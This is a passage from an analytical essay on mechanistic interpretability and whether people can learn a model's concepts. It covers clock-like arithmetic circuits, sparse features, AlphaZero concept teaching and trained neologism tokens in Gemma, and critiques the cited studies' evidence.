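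Some models use the circle to calculate with days of the week. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation for Monday to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

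*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months using ordinary addition, rather than by moving around the circle like the hand of a clock. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14 or 114. Most of the model's mistakes occur when the answer runs past the end of the cycle. This fits the account, because those answers need an extra conversion step, whereas moving around a circle would be no harder at that point.

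The gaps between the days are also misleading, because a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday looks as if it should mean Tuesday night. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at an early layer and found that its output barely changed near each day, then changed rapidly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at a late layer, which may be why earlier researchers thought the circle was continuous.

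Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day shifts the activation towards the day before. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering partway towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but steering in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not in the positions between days on the circle.

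### Comparing a model's arrangement with people's

People can learn more from a larger arrangement of concepts. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) represented each concept, such as "cat", by the neurons in a language model that are most responsible for it. Concepts that people consider similar also had similar representations, and these similarities matched people's judgments about as closely as people's judgments matched one another. The match was better than for SAE features or for word and sentence embeddings, which are standard numerical summaries of meaning.

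This is good evidence that models arrange many familiar concepts much as people do. It fits the finding that people more easily recognise an image model's features when the model shares their broad categories. But Fedzechkina and colleagues started with concepts that already had names, so their comparison can't show what an unfamiliar feature is.

### Whether position is enough

Suppose someone sees the circle of days without labels. If the seven points are evenly spaced, rotating the circle by one place, so that Monday becomes Tuesday and so on, changes none of the distances between them. Flipping it so that the days run backwards doesn't change them either. Counting the original, 14 labellings give the same distances. From the shape alone, the person can tell that seven things form a cycle, but not that they are days or which one is Monday.

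Concepts are easier to identify from their similarities to each other when those similarities are uneven. Suppose "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8 in a model, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to "car". Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" leaves all the similarities the same. If we add "wolf", with a similarity of 0.9 to "dog" and 0.6 to "cat", swapping the labels changes the similarities. With hundreds of concepts, there may be only one way to match the model's arrangement exactly to a person's.

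The match is never exact, though. Two concepts that are close together have similar distances to everything else, so swapping their labels hardly changes how well the two arrangements agree. Position is therefore least informative for telling a feature from its neighbours, which is where people most need help.

A few known points remove most of the ambiguity, as Monday and Tuesday do for the circle, but someone has to identify them from examples or from their effects. A feature's position also reveals little about its scope. Knowing that a feature lies between Monday and Wednesday doesn't show whether it responds to "Tues." or to the title of a song about Tuesday. A structural explanation can only extend a set of concepts that a person already has.

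### A network that adds by turning

The best case for mechanistic explanation is a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, meaning that the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113. A clock's count restarts at 12, so 7 + 8 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models, on 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. The network learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly, and the researchers worked out the method it used.

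Their account is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Seven is at 210 degrees and eight is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, or three o'clock.

The network has no angles to add. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which for 7 are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 are −0.5 and −0.87. It combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

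cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. Three o'clock scores 1, but two and four o'clock score nearly as high, at 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours.

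The network solves this by using several circles at once, on which the same numbers go around at different speeds. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a faster circle separates neighbouring answers more sharply but has several peaks, so it can't pick out the right answer by itself. In the clock example, a second hand that turns five times as fast moves 150 degrees per hour, and adding the two scores gives:

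| Possible answer | Normal speed | Five times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead grows from 0.13 to 1, because the two waves reach their peaks together only at the right answer. The real network mainly uses five speeds:

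score of c = sum of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Here αₖ is the weight of each wave. This formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five speeds reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### What a person can do with this account

Someone who understands the formula can make predictions about the network, without running it, that a label such as "modular arithmetic" would not suggest. If researchers removed every speed except 14, each step from one number to the next would move the hand 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps would move it 112/113, almost a full turn. Answers 8 too high or too low should therefore score nearly as well as the right one.

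Nanda and colleagues also used their account to explain why the network's ability to answer new questions seemed to appear suddenly during training, long after it had memorised its examples. They tracked how well the network did with only the five speeds and how well it did without them, and found that the method had been forming gradually before the sudden improvement. The improvement came when training removed what the network had memorised.

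This comes close to meeting all five criteria for a usable concept. The person knows which inputs make a neuron active, because most neurons each follow waves of a single speed. They can tell one neuron's speed from another's, predict the effect of removing it, and reason about untested cases. The main reservation is that only the researchers themselves have shown they can do this. Nobody seems to have taught the account to others and measured their predictions.

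### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks appeared to use a different method, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named the pizza. It called the earlier method the clock. The pizza skips the multiplication and adds the two cosines together and the two sines together. For 7 and 8 this gives (−1.37, −1.37), which points to 225 degrees, halfway between the two numbers. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, which is the position of 3, the right answer. But 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, give 45 degrees, so later parts of the network have to treat opposite directions as the same.

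The two methods should also differ in their weaknesses. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, their arrows cancel and the pizza method gets no signal at that speed, whereas the clock method's signal is equally strong for every pair. Someone who applied the clock account to a pizza network would predict its answers correctly but be wrong about which sums are hard for it. A single network can contain several methods in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

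Later work undermined the distinction. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reexamined a clock network and a pizza network from the original study. In both, the activations formed the filled disc that comes from adding arrows, with more than 99 percent of their variance in two dimensions. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza network. The paper concludes that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

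Their result is about how the first layer combines the two numbers. It does not contradict the finding that the final scores of Nanda and colleagues' network are close to a sum of waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the networks share at a more abstract level. Each speed narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in all of the sets.

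Two years after researchers seemed to have fully explained one of the simplest networks in the field, others were revising a central step of the explanation. A person who had learned only that several waves peak at the same answer would not have had to correct anything.

### Tracing single answers in language models

No single formula describes how a language model works. In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* introduced attribution graphs, which explain a model's answer to one prompt. The researchers replace part of the model with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then draw a graph whose nodes are active features and whose arrows show how much each feature contributes to others. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the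 Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento.

The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own work, and they didn't ask anyone else to predict anything from the graphs.

Even when a graph correctly shows an arrow from "coffee" to "morning", the labels can mislead readers about what the two features respond to. Ronge and colleagues checked all the features in their SAEs with "coffee" in the label and found that only five were active on "macchiato". The ones active on "cappuccino" responded only to the fragment "app". A reader who trusted the "coffee" label would expect the same path for a question about macchiatos, and would usually be wrong. Showing example inputs beside each node helps, but a graph with dozens of nodes then takes a long time to read.

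### Reading a feature from the weights

Some features may have no topic that a label could name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights directly to calculate which tokens activate a feature and which tokens it promotes. A feature passed their test if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and, to the model, similar meanings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged across layers, about 24 percent of features passed in one Gemma 2 model and about 26 percent in another.

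These figures don't mean that three quarters of features are unintelligible. The researchers set each threshold at the median for one layer, so a different choice would give a different share. An intelligible feature, such as one for regret, might also fail, since words for regret are spelled in many ways.

Liu and Deng found other features that affect attention, the process that determines which earlier tokens a model uses at each point. Removing one of these changed the next layer's attention far more than removing a comparable feature. Labels written from example passages would describe where such a feature occurs but not what it does. A person could still form a concept of the feature, but it would describe a function, such as making the model use this word when it processes later ones, rather than a subject like coffee.

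### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to build models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

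One circuit closes a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron in the circuit responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Attention uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. A reader can follow every step without knowing trigonometry.

People learn about the new sparse model this way, but not about the models already in use. Sparse models also take far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, and the examples so far are simple.

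### How much detail a person can use

Researchers who pursue exact mechanisms want to leave as little abstraction unexplained as possible. The circle of months supports their case. It was accurate and attractive but suggested the wrong method, and only a detailed study of the computation revealed that the model used addition. An exact account also shows where a model will fail, which a summary of its usual behaviour may not.

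Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that an exact description of a model's mechanisms is the wrong goal. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't meaningfully understand it. It is also unclear how detailed a description should be. Below a model's neurons are the code, the silicon and the atoms, and nobody thinks that listing atoms would explain the model. They compare exact descriptions to a word for the precise placement of the chairs around a table, which would be too specific to use again. A good word leaves out enough detail to apply widely but keeps enough to be informative.

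The worm is an imperfect comparison. Its wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or what signals they send, whereas researchers know every weight in an artificial network and can repeat any experiment on it. Williams and colleagues reply more generally that mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and also have its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, and both levels are equally mechanistic. Researchers can therefore look for mechanisms without describing everything at the lowest level.

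An account can also seem too detailed to understand because researchers are using the wrong concepts. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use a dense mixture of waves with no pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture becomes simple if we write each number as a power of one fixed number. Multiplying powers means adding their exponents, so the network is again adding on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1.

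Hewitt and colleagues can answer that someone had to supply that idea, and that nothing guarantees a similarly short one for most of what a language model does. Mechanistic methods produce explanations whose parts aren't selected for what people can learn. The attribution graphs partly support this, since three quarters of them didn't satisfy even the experts who designed them.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how often an exact mechanism in a large model has a short summary that is still true. Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is an encouraging case. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer, and removing them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. A person can use this result without remembering the neurons. Knowing only that the model adds first and converts later, they can guess that when it gets "twenty months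 after October" wrong, it may still have computed the correct sum, 30. The correct sum was present in 63 percent of the tests on month questions that the model had answered wrongly. How the model turns the sum into a month remains unexplained.

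## Whether people can learn concepts they did not already have

It is easy to summarise how Llama 3.1 8B handles months, partly because people already know how to add. A model may also use patterns that people have no word or concept for. A better label can't convey such a pattern, so people would have to learn it as a new concept.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues think this situation is common, and conclude that people need new words, or neologisms, to understand AI. Their argument rests on four premises:

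1. People and models divide up the world differently.
2. Familiar words hide the difference.
3. A useful word is neither too detailed nor too general.
4. People can learn a new concept only if it lies within their reach.

They assume the first premise rather than prove it, and expect that a closer look would reveal differences even where people and models seem to share a concept. One of their examples is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. It surprised the best human players. There may have been a general idea behind it, but nobody has worked out what it was.

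For the second premise, Hewitt and colleagues cite a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called a sentiment neuron, because its activity matched people's ratings of whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in ways nobody has studied yet. The "coffee" feature that also responded to "coffin" is a good example of the kind of difference they worry about.

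The third premise comes from how language changes. People coin words, and the ones that survive all have some use, whether they are fairly precise, like "doomscroll", or fairly vague, like "vibe". The fourth comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

The first two premises give people a reason to distrust familiar labels, but instead of adopting a new word, people could keep the old label and list its exceptions. Adding a small M to "sentiment" still leaves people tempted to think of ordinary sentiment. A completely unfamiliar word would avoid this, but it means nothing to people until they learn what it refers to. The proposal therefore depends most on the fourth premise.

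### Whether models converge on human concepts

One objection is that the gap between people and models will close by itself as models improve. The best-known evidence for convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. They suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) spells out the prediction that if human brains also approximate that reality, larger models should match brain recordings better. But Huh and colleagues mainly compared models with other models, which leaves open how close the models are to people.

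Chess offers more direct evidence. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the program's activations. Some of these concepts evidently reflect the game itself and not just human habits.

Other results count against convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters arrange the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.612 and models with random weights scored 0.864, so much of the similarity seems to come from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. The trained models also reasoned differently despite their similar representations. The paper compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike although their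 brain systems for planning and action differ widely between species.

Even a perfect match between two models would not settle what they represent. Suppose a network represents foxes at dusk the same way it represents dogs. It may represent "dog" and sometimes make mistakes, or it may represent "dog or fox at dusk" and make none. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't solve it. A second network with the same arrangement could also have either content. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no agreement about what models are supposed to be converging on.

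*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, studies a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained probes to detect from its activations whether a position illustrated one of six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The best probes were right about 85 percent of the time in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. The researchers conclude that the network's thinking becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. A more mundane explanation is that by then the network has already used the information about the centre and no longer needs it. When a probe fails, a human concept may be missing, but an unfamiliar one has not necessarily replaced it.

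In their other, more informative experiment, they had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start on random squares. Probes trained on ordinary chess did 1 to 12 percentage points worse on these positions, depending on the concept and the type of probe. A direction that seems to represent a human concept in familiar positions may therefore match it less well in unfamiliar ones.

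Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but should widen as models overtake them. However, surpassing people doesn't necessarily require concepts they lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A program that wins by looking further ahead may have no concepts its opponents lack. Hewitt and colleagues also mention prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response. These are better evidence of a lasting difference, but people may never be able to grasp such patterns, in which case a new word wouldn't help.

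### Whether existing words are enough

Another objection is that people can describe anything new by combining words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that every concept may have such a description, but think it would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

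If a description can convey a concept, a new word for it is a convenience, though perhaps a large one. New words would matter more for concepts that descriptions can't convey, but people would have to learn those concepts in some other way, such as from examples. Schut and colleagues tried to teach people AlphaZero's concepts from examples in a study released as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2025.

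### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

They treated a concept as knowledge that one can teach, and assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They were looking for ideas behind whole plans, not single moves. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through a tree of possible continuations, so for any position the researchers could compare the line it judged best with worse lines from the same tree. They then looked for a direction v that solves this problem:

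make |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … as small as possible

while keeping v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line

Here z⁺ is the activation vector at one step of the best line, and z⁻ is the vector at the same step of a worse line. Keeping the sum small leaves most entries of v at zero. A vector of all zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the inequality needs a margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The optimisation problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is merely good.

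Suppose a layer has three neurons, and at some step the best line gives activations of (3, 1, 2) and a worse line gives (1, 1, 4). The direction (1, 0, 0) passes, because 3 is greater than 1, but (0, 0, 1) fails, because 2 is less than 4. Every further comparison rules out more directions. Schut and colleagues included worse lines that branch off at different points, partly to avoid directions that mix unrelated ideas.

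The researchers took their positions from places where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one hadn't. They also chose layers where activations varied along more independent directions for AlphaZero's own games than for grandmasters' games. In layer 19, for example, there were 8,269 such directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

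### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's test positions. They trained it on other positions that fitted the concept, called prototypes, and checked whether it then agreed with the final version more often on the test positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

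Students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Those trained on prototypes did better even when tested on random positions, which suggests that prototypes are good training material in general and don't only teach one concept.

The researchers then tested whether each concept was novel. They tried to rebuild its direction from a limited number of directions found in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number found in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

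The novelty test measures what people play, which isn't quite the same as what they know. Grandmasters often avoid complicated plans because they have little time or might make a mistake, so they may understand ideas that seldom appear in their games.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants had all won a world championship title of some kind and ranked in the top 0.004 percent of players worldwide. Each worked on three or four concepts, in three phases. First they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines. Finally they tried four new puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, gave no verbal explanations, and did not tell the players which puzzles shared a concept. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

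| Grandmaster | Before | After | More puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The 2025 version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Nearly half of that improvement came from one person, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle out of 16, which could easily be luck.

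Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is too low. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so the standard error consistent with these results is at least about 0.3. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11 percent of the time.

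### What the grandmasters may have learned

The study had no control group of grandmasters. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), acknowledges that nobody tested the grandmasters on a concept they hadn't studied. They may have learned only to look for the sort of move that a chess engine would choose. Schut doubts that this had much effect, because top players already work with engines all the time, and adds that it would be a useful lesson anyway. Even if useful, that lesson wouldn't give anyone a concept of a particular direction in AlphaZero. The study did have a suitable comparison for its neural-network students, which was training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The equivalent for grandmasters would be to show some of them AlphaZero's lines for random positions.

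Scoring grandmasters by whether they chose AlphaZero's move can also understate or overstate what they understood. In the last phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else, and got no credit. A grandmaster can also choose the right move without seeing the plan behind it. In the first phase, when tested on a concept about accepting a loss of material in return for space and active pieces, one grandmaster chose AlphaZero's pawn advance but missed the queen move meant to follow it.

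The same grandmaster apparently didn't learn that concept. In a new puzzle, AlphaZero pushed a pawn on the edge of the board instead of trying to win back material right away. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn to weaken Black's position. Schut suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult, or that people would need more examples.

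Results were better for another concept, on which one grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to that square. The pawn move exposed Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". In the last phase, the grandmaster found a bishop move that drove a rook to a passive square and another that stopped an enemy pawn from advancing.

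Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what these moves have in common. Their best description is that the plans exploit weaknesses in the opponent's position to improve the player's own pieces and prevent counterplay. Chess players already knew each of these ideas, but not this way of combining them. The researchers also made a graph connecting AlphaZero's concepts to known ones, which linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. However, the graph contained 29 percent of all possible links, so a link to a known concept doesn't narrow down a new concept's meaning much.

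If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they learned a pattern that nobody can yet state. This is possible, since people can sort cases without being able to say how. But no one in the study had to sort positions. Every puzzle in the last phase illustrated a concept the grandmaster had studied, so the results don't show whether the grandmaster could tell when a concept applied. No one had to predict how changing a direction would change AlphaZero's play, either. The study is still promising evidence that people can learn from a model's internal representations.

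### Training a new word

With language models, researchers can take a different approach: they can add a word to the model's vocabulary and observe its effect. Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one new token and train only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model therefore processes any prompt without the new word as it did before.

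To train a word for wrong answers, for example, they took 700 questions, added a request for an answer of the new kind, and paired each question with deliberately wrong answers. Training adjusted the embedding to make these answers more likely than the model's usual ones. They did this for seven properties with the small model Gemma 3 4B, then tried the words on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers:

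gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of training answers − ordinary score)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7 sentences. A word that brought the average down to 15.8 would close 27.1 sentences of that gap, or 65 percent.

| Property | New word | Model's description of it | Best synonym |
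|---|---|---|---|
| long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked very well, except the one for long answers. For four of five more complicated concepts from AxBench, they worked about as well as describing the concept in the prompt.

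### Asking the model what the word means

The other columns of the table come from asking Gemma to explain the new words, although its training included no definitions of them. For the wrong-answer word, one reply described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve such questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarise the replies as an instruction. They then replaced the new word with this instruction and measured the effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The instructions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 92 percent for the new words.

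This is a sensible check against invented explanations, but it tests whether a description influences a model, not whether it informs a person. The summary for the wrong-answer word recommended random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. That summary closed 127 percent of the gap, but a person reading it might conclude that the word meant gibberish. The summaries may also depend less on Gemma's self-knowledge than they seem to. The researchers suspect that Gemini's summary for the "like" word reflected how often Gemma had used "like" in its replies, a pattern that anyone reading the replies could notice.

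Hewitt and colleagues also asked for single-word synonyms. For a new word that meant a one-sentence answer, Gemma's suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never encountered the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably change a model's behaviour but seem unrelated to the meaning as people understand it. Another is "unrivaled", which closed a quarter of the gap between ordinary and flattering answers.

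Some of these synonyms may be left over from the embeddings' starting point. The embeddings for flattery, refusal, wrong answers and "like" all started as copies of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and those for flattery included "unique" and "unmatched". The starting point doesn't explain "lack", or why "unrivaled" works. But people might well write a short answer too if asked for "a lack answer", and nobody asked them. "Lack" works on both Gemma and Gemini, but Google makes both, so this is only weak evidence that models in general share a vocabulary that people don't.

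### Naming, invoking and possessing a concept

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the concept, so they already had it. There are two exceptions. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for what Gemma considers a good answer, using the answers it had rated highest and lowest. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers requested as extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as extremely "not good". The low-rated answers included refusals, so people could learn something about Gemma's standards from the word. They later trained a word for answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the word, and 28 percent of the time when the prompt contained examples instead. People can also combine this word with others to ask for an answer that is short,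 full of numbers and likely.

Someone who makes that request can name and invoke the machine concept but may have no idea what makes an answer likely for Gemini. They couldn't pick the likelier of two answers or predict how the word would change the response to an unusual prompt. They are much like someone who steers a feature because its label sounds right.

Having a name for a concept doesn't guarantee that people can invoke it. Go players know which move "move 37" refers to, but nobody can use the name to get another move based on the same idea. The grandmasters never had names for AlphaZero's concepts, yet the most successful of them may have learned one well enough to find a move they would have missed before.

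New words could make it easier to test whether people can go from invoking a concept to possessing it. Researchers could train a model to associate a new word with a property that they keep secret, let people use the word in as many prompts as they like, and then ask them to sort new answers by whether the prompt contained the word. This would give people far more practice than the grandmasters, who had only four worked examples of each concept.

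## Whether feature explanations help people in practical tasks

The grandmasters solved more chess puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines, but nobody knows how much they would have improved by studying something else for as long. The same doubt applies to any claim that an explanation helped. The fifth premise therefore requires evidence that people who have an explanation of a model's features do better at some task than people who see only the model's inputs and outputs.

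### What a fair test needs

The simplest task is to predict what a model will answer, which researchers call simulating the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people do this. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's decision. They don't explain features, but the same study design would work for feature explanations. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images.

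Some participants saw a heatmap with each image they studied, and others saw none. A control group saw heatmaps that depended only on the image, not the classifier, in case seeing any heatmap makes people look more carefully. Nobody saw a heatmap while making predictions, because a heatmap can reveal the classifier's answer. If it were red whenever the classifier answered "wolf" and blue whenever it answered "husky", participants could score 100 percent without learning how the classifier decides.

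In one task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the images in the study, so participants who simply identified the animal would predict its answer correctly only half the time. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for this task and two others.

| Task | No heatmap | Uninformative heatmap | Best type of heatmap |
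|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

Heatmaps helped a lot with the huskies, somewhat with the leaves and not at all with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not what it detects there. Knowing that the classifier uses the ears doesn't help much when both kinds of fox have similar ears. Feature explanations are meant to show what the classifier detects, but the study didn't test any.

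People who are asked whether an explanation helped can't know how they would have done without it, and they may like it because it is well written or agrees with what they already thought. Asking them is still much easier than measuring how they do with and without the explanation.

### Predicting a classifier's choice from its features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested features directly in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. The last layer of an image classifier usually scores each class with a weighted sum of thousands of features (here, single neurons). Wong and colleagues replaced this layer with a sparse one that used only 20 to 30 features per class, which lowered accuracy on a standard set of images from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

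Crowd workers then saw pictures of five features that the classifier used for a class, along with the features' weights, but weren't told which class it was. They chose which of three photographs the classifier would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 percent with the original layer. Guessing would give 33.3 percent.

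The sparse and original layers draw on the same neurons, so the original layer's neurons need not be harder to recognise. Five features probably reveal less about the original layer's decisions because those depend on thousands. Removing the ten most important features for each class reduced the original classifier's accuracy to 55 percent and the sparse one's to 11 percent. Someone could have a good concept of every feature they had seen and still be unable to predict the output of a model that relies on many others.

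The study had no group without explanations, but random guessing is a reasonable baseline because people who didn't know the class would have had almost nothing else to go on. A bigger limitation is that the pictures stayed visible while people chose, so the result shows that they could match features to photographs and combine several features, but not that they had learned anything they could use later.

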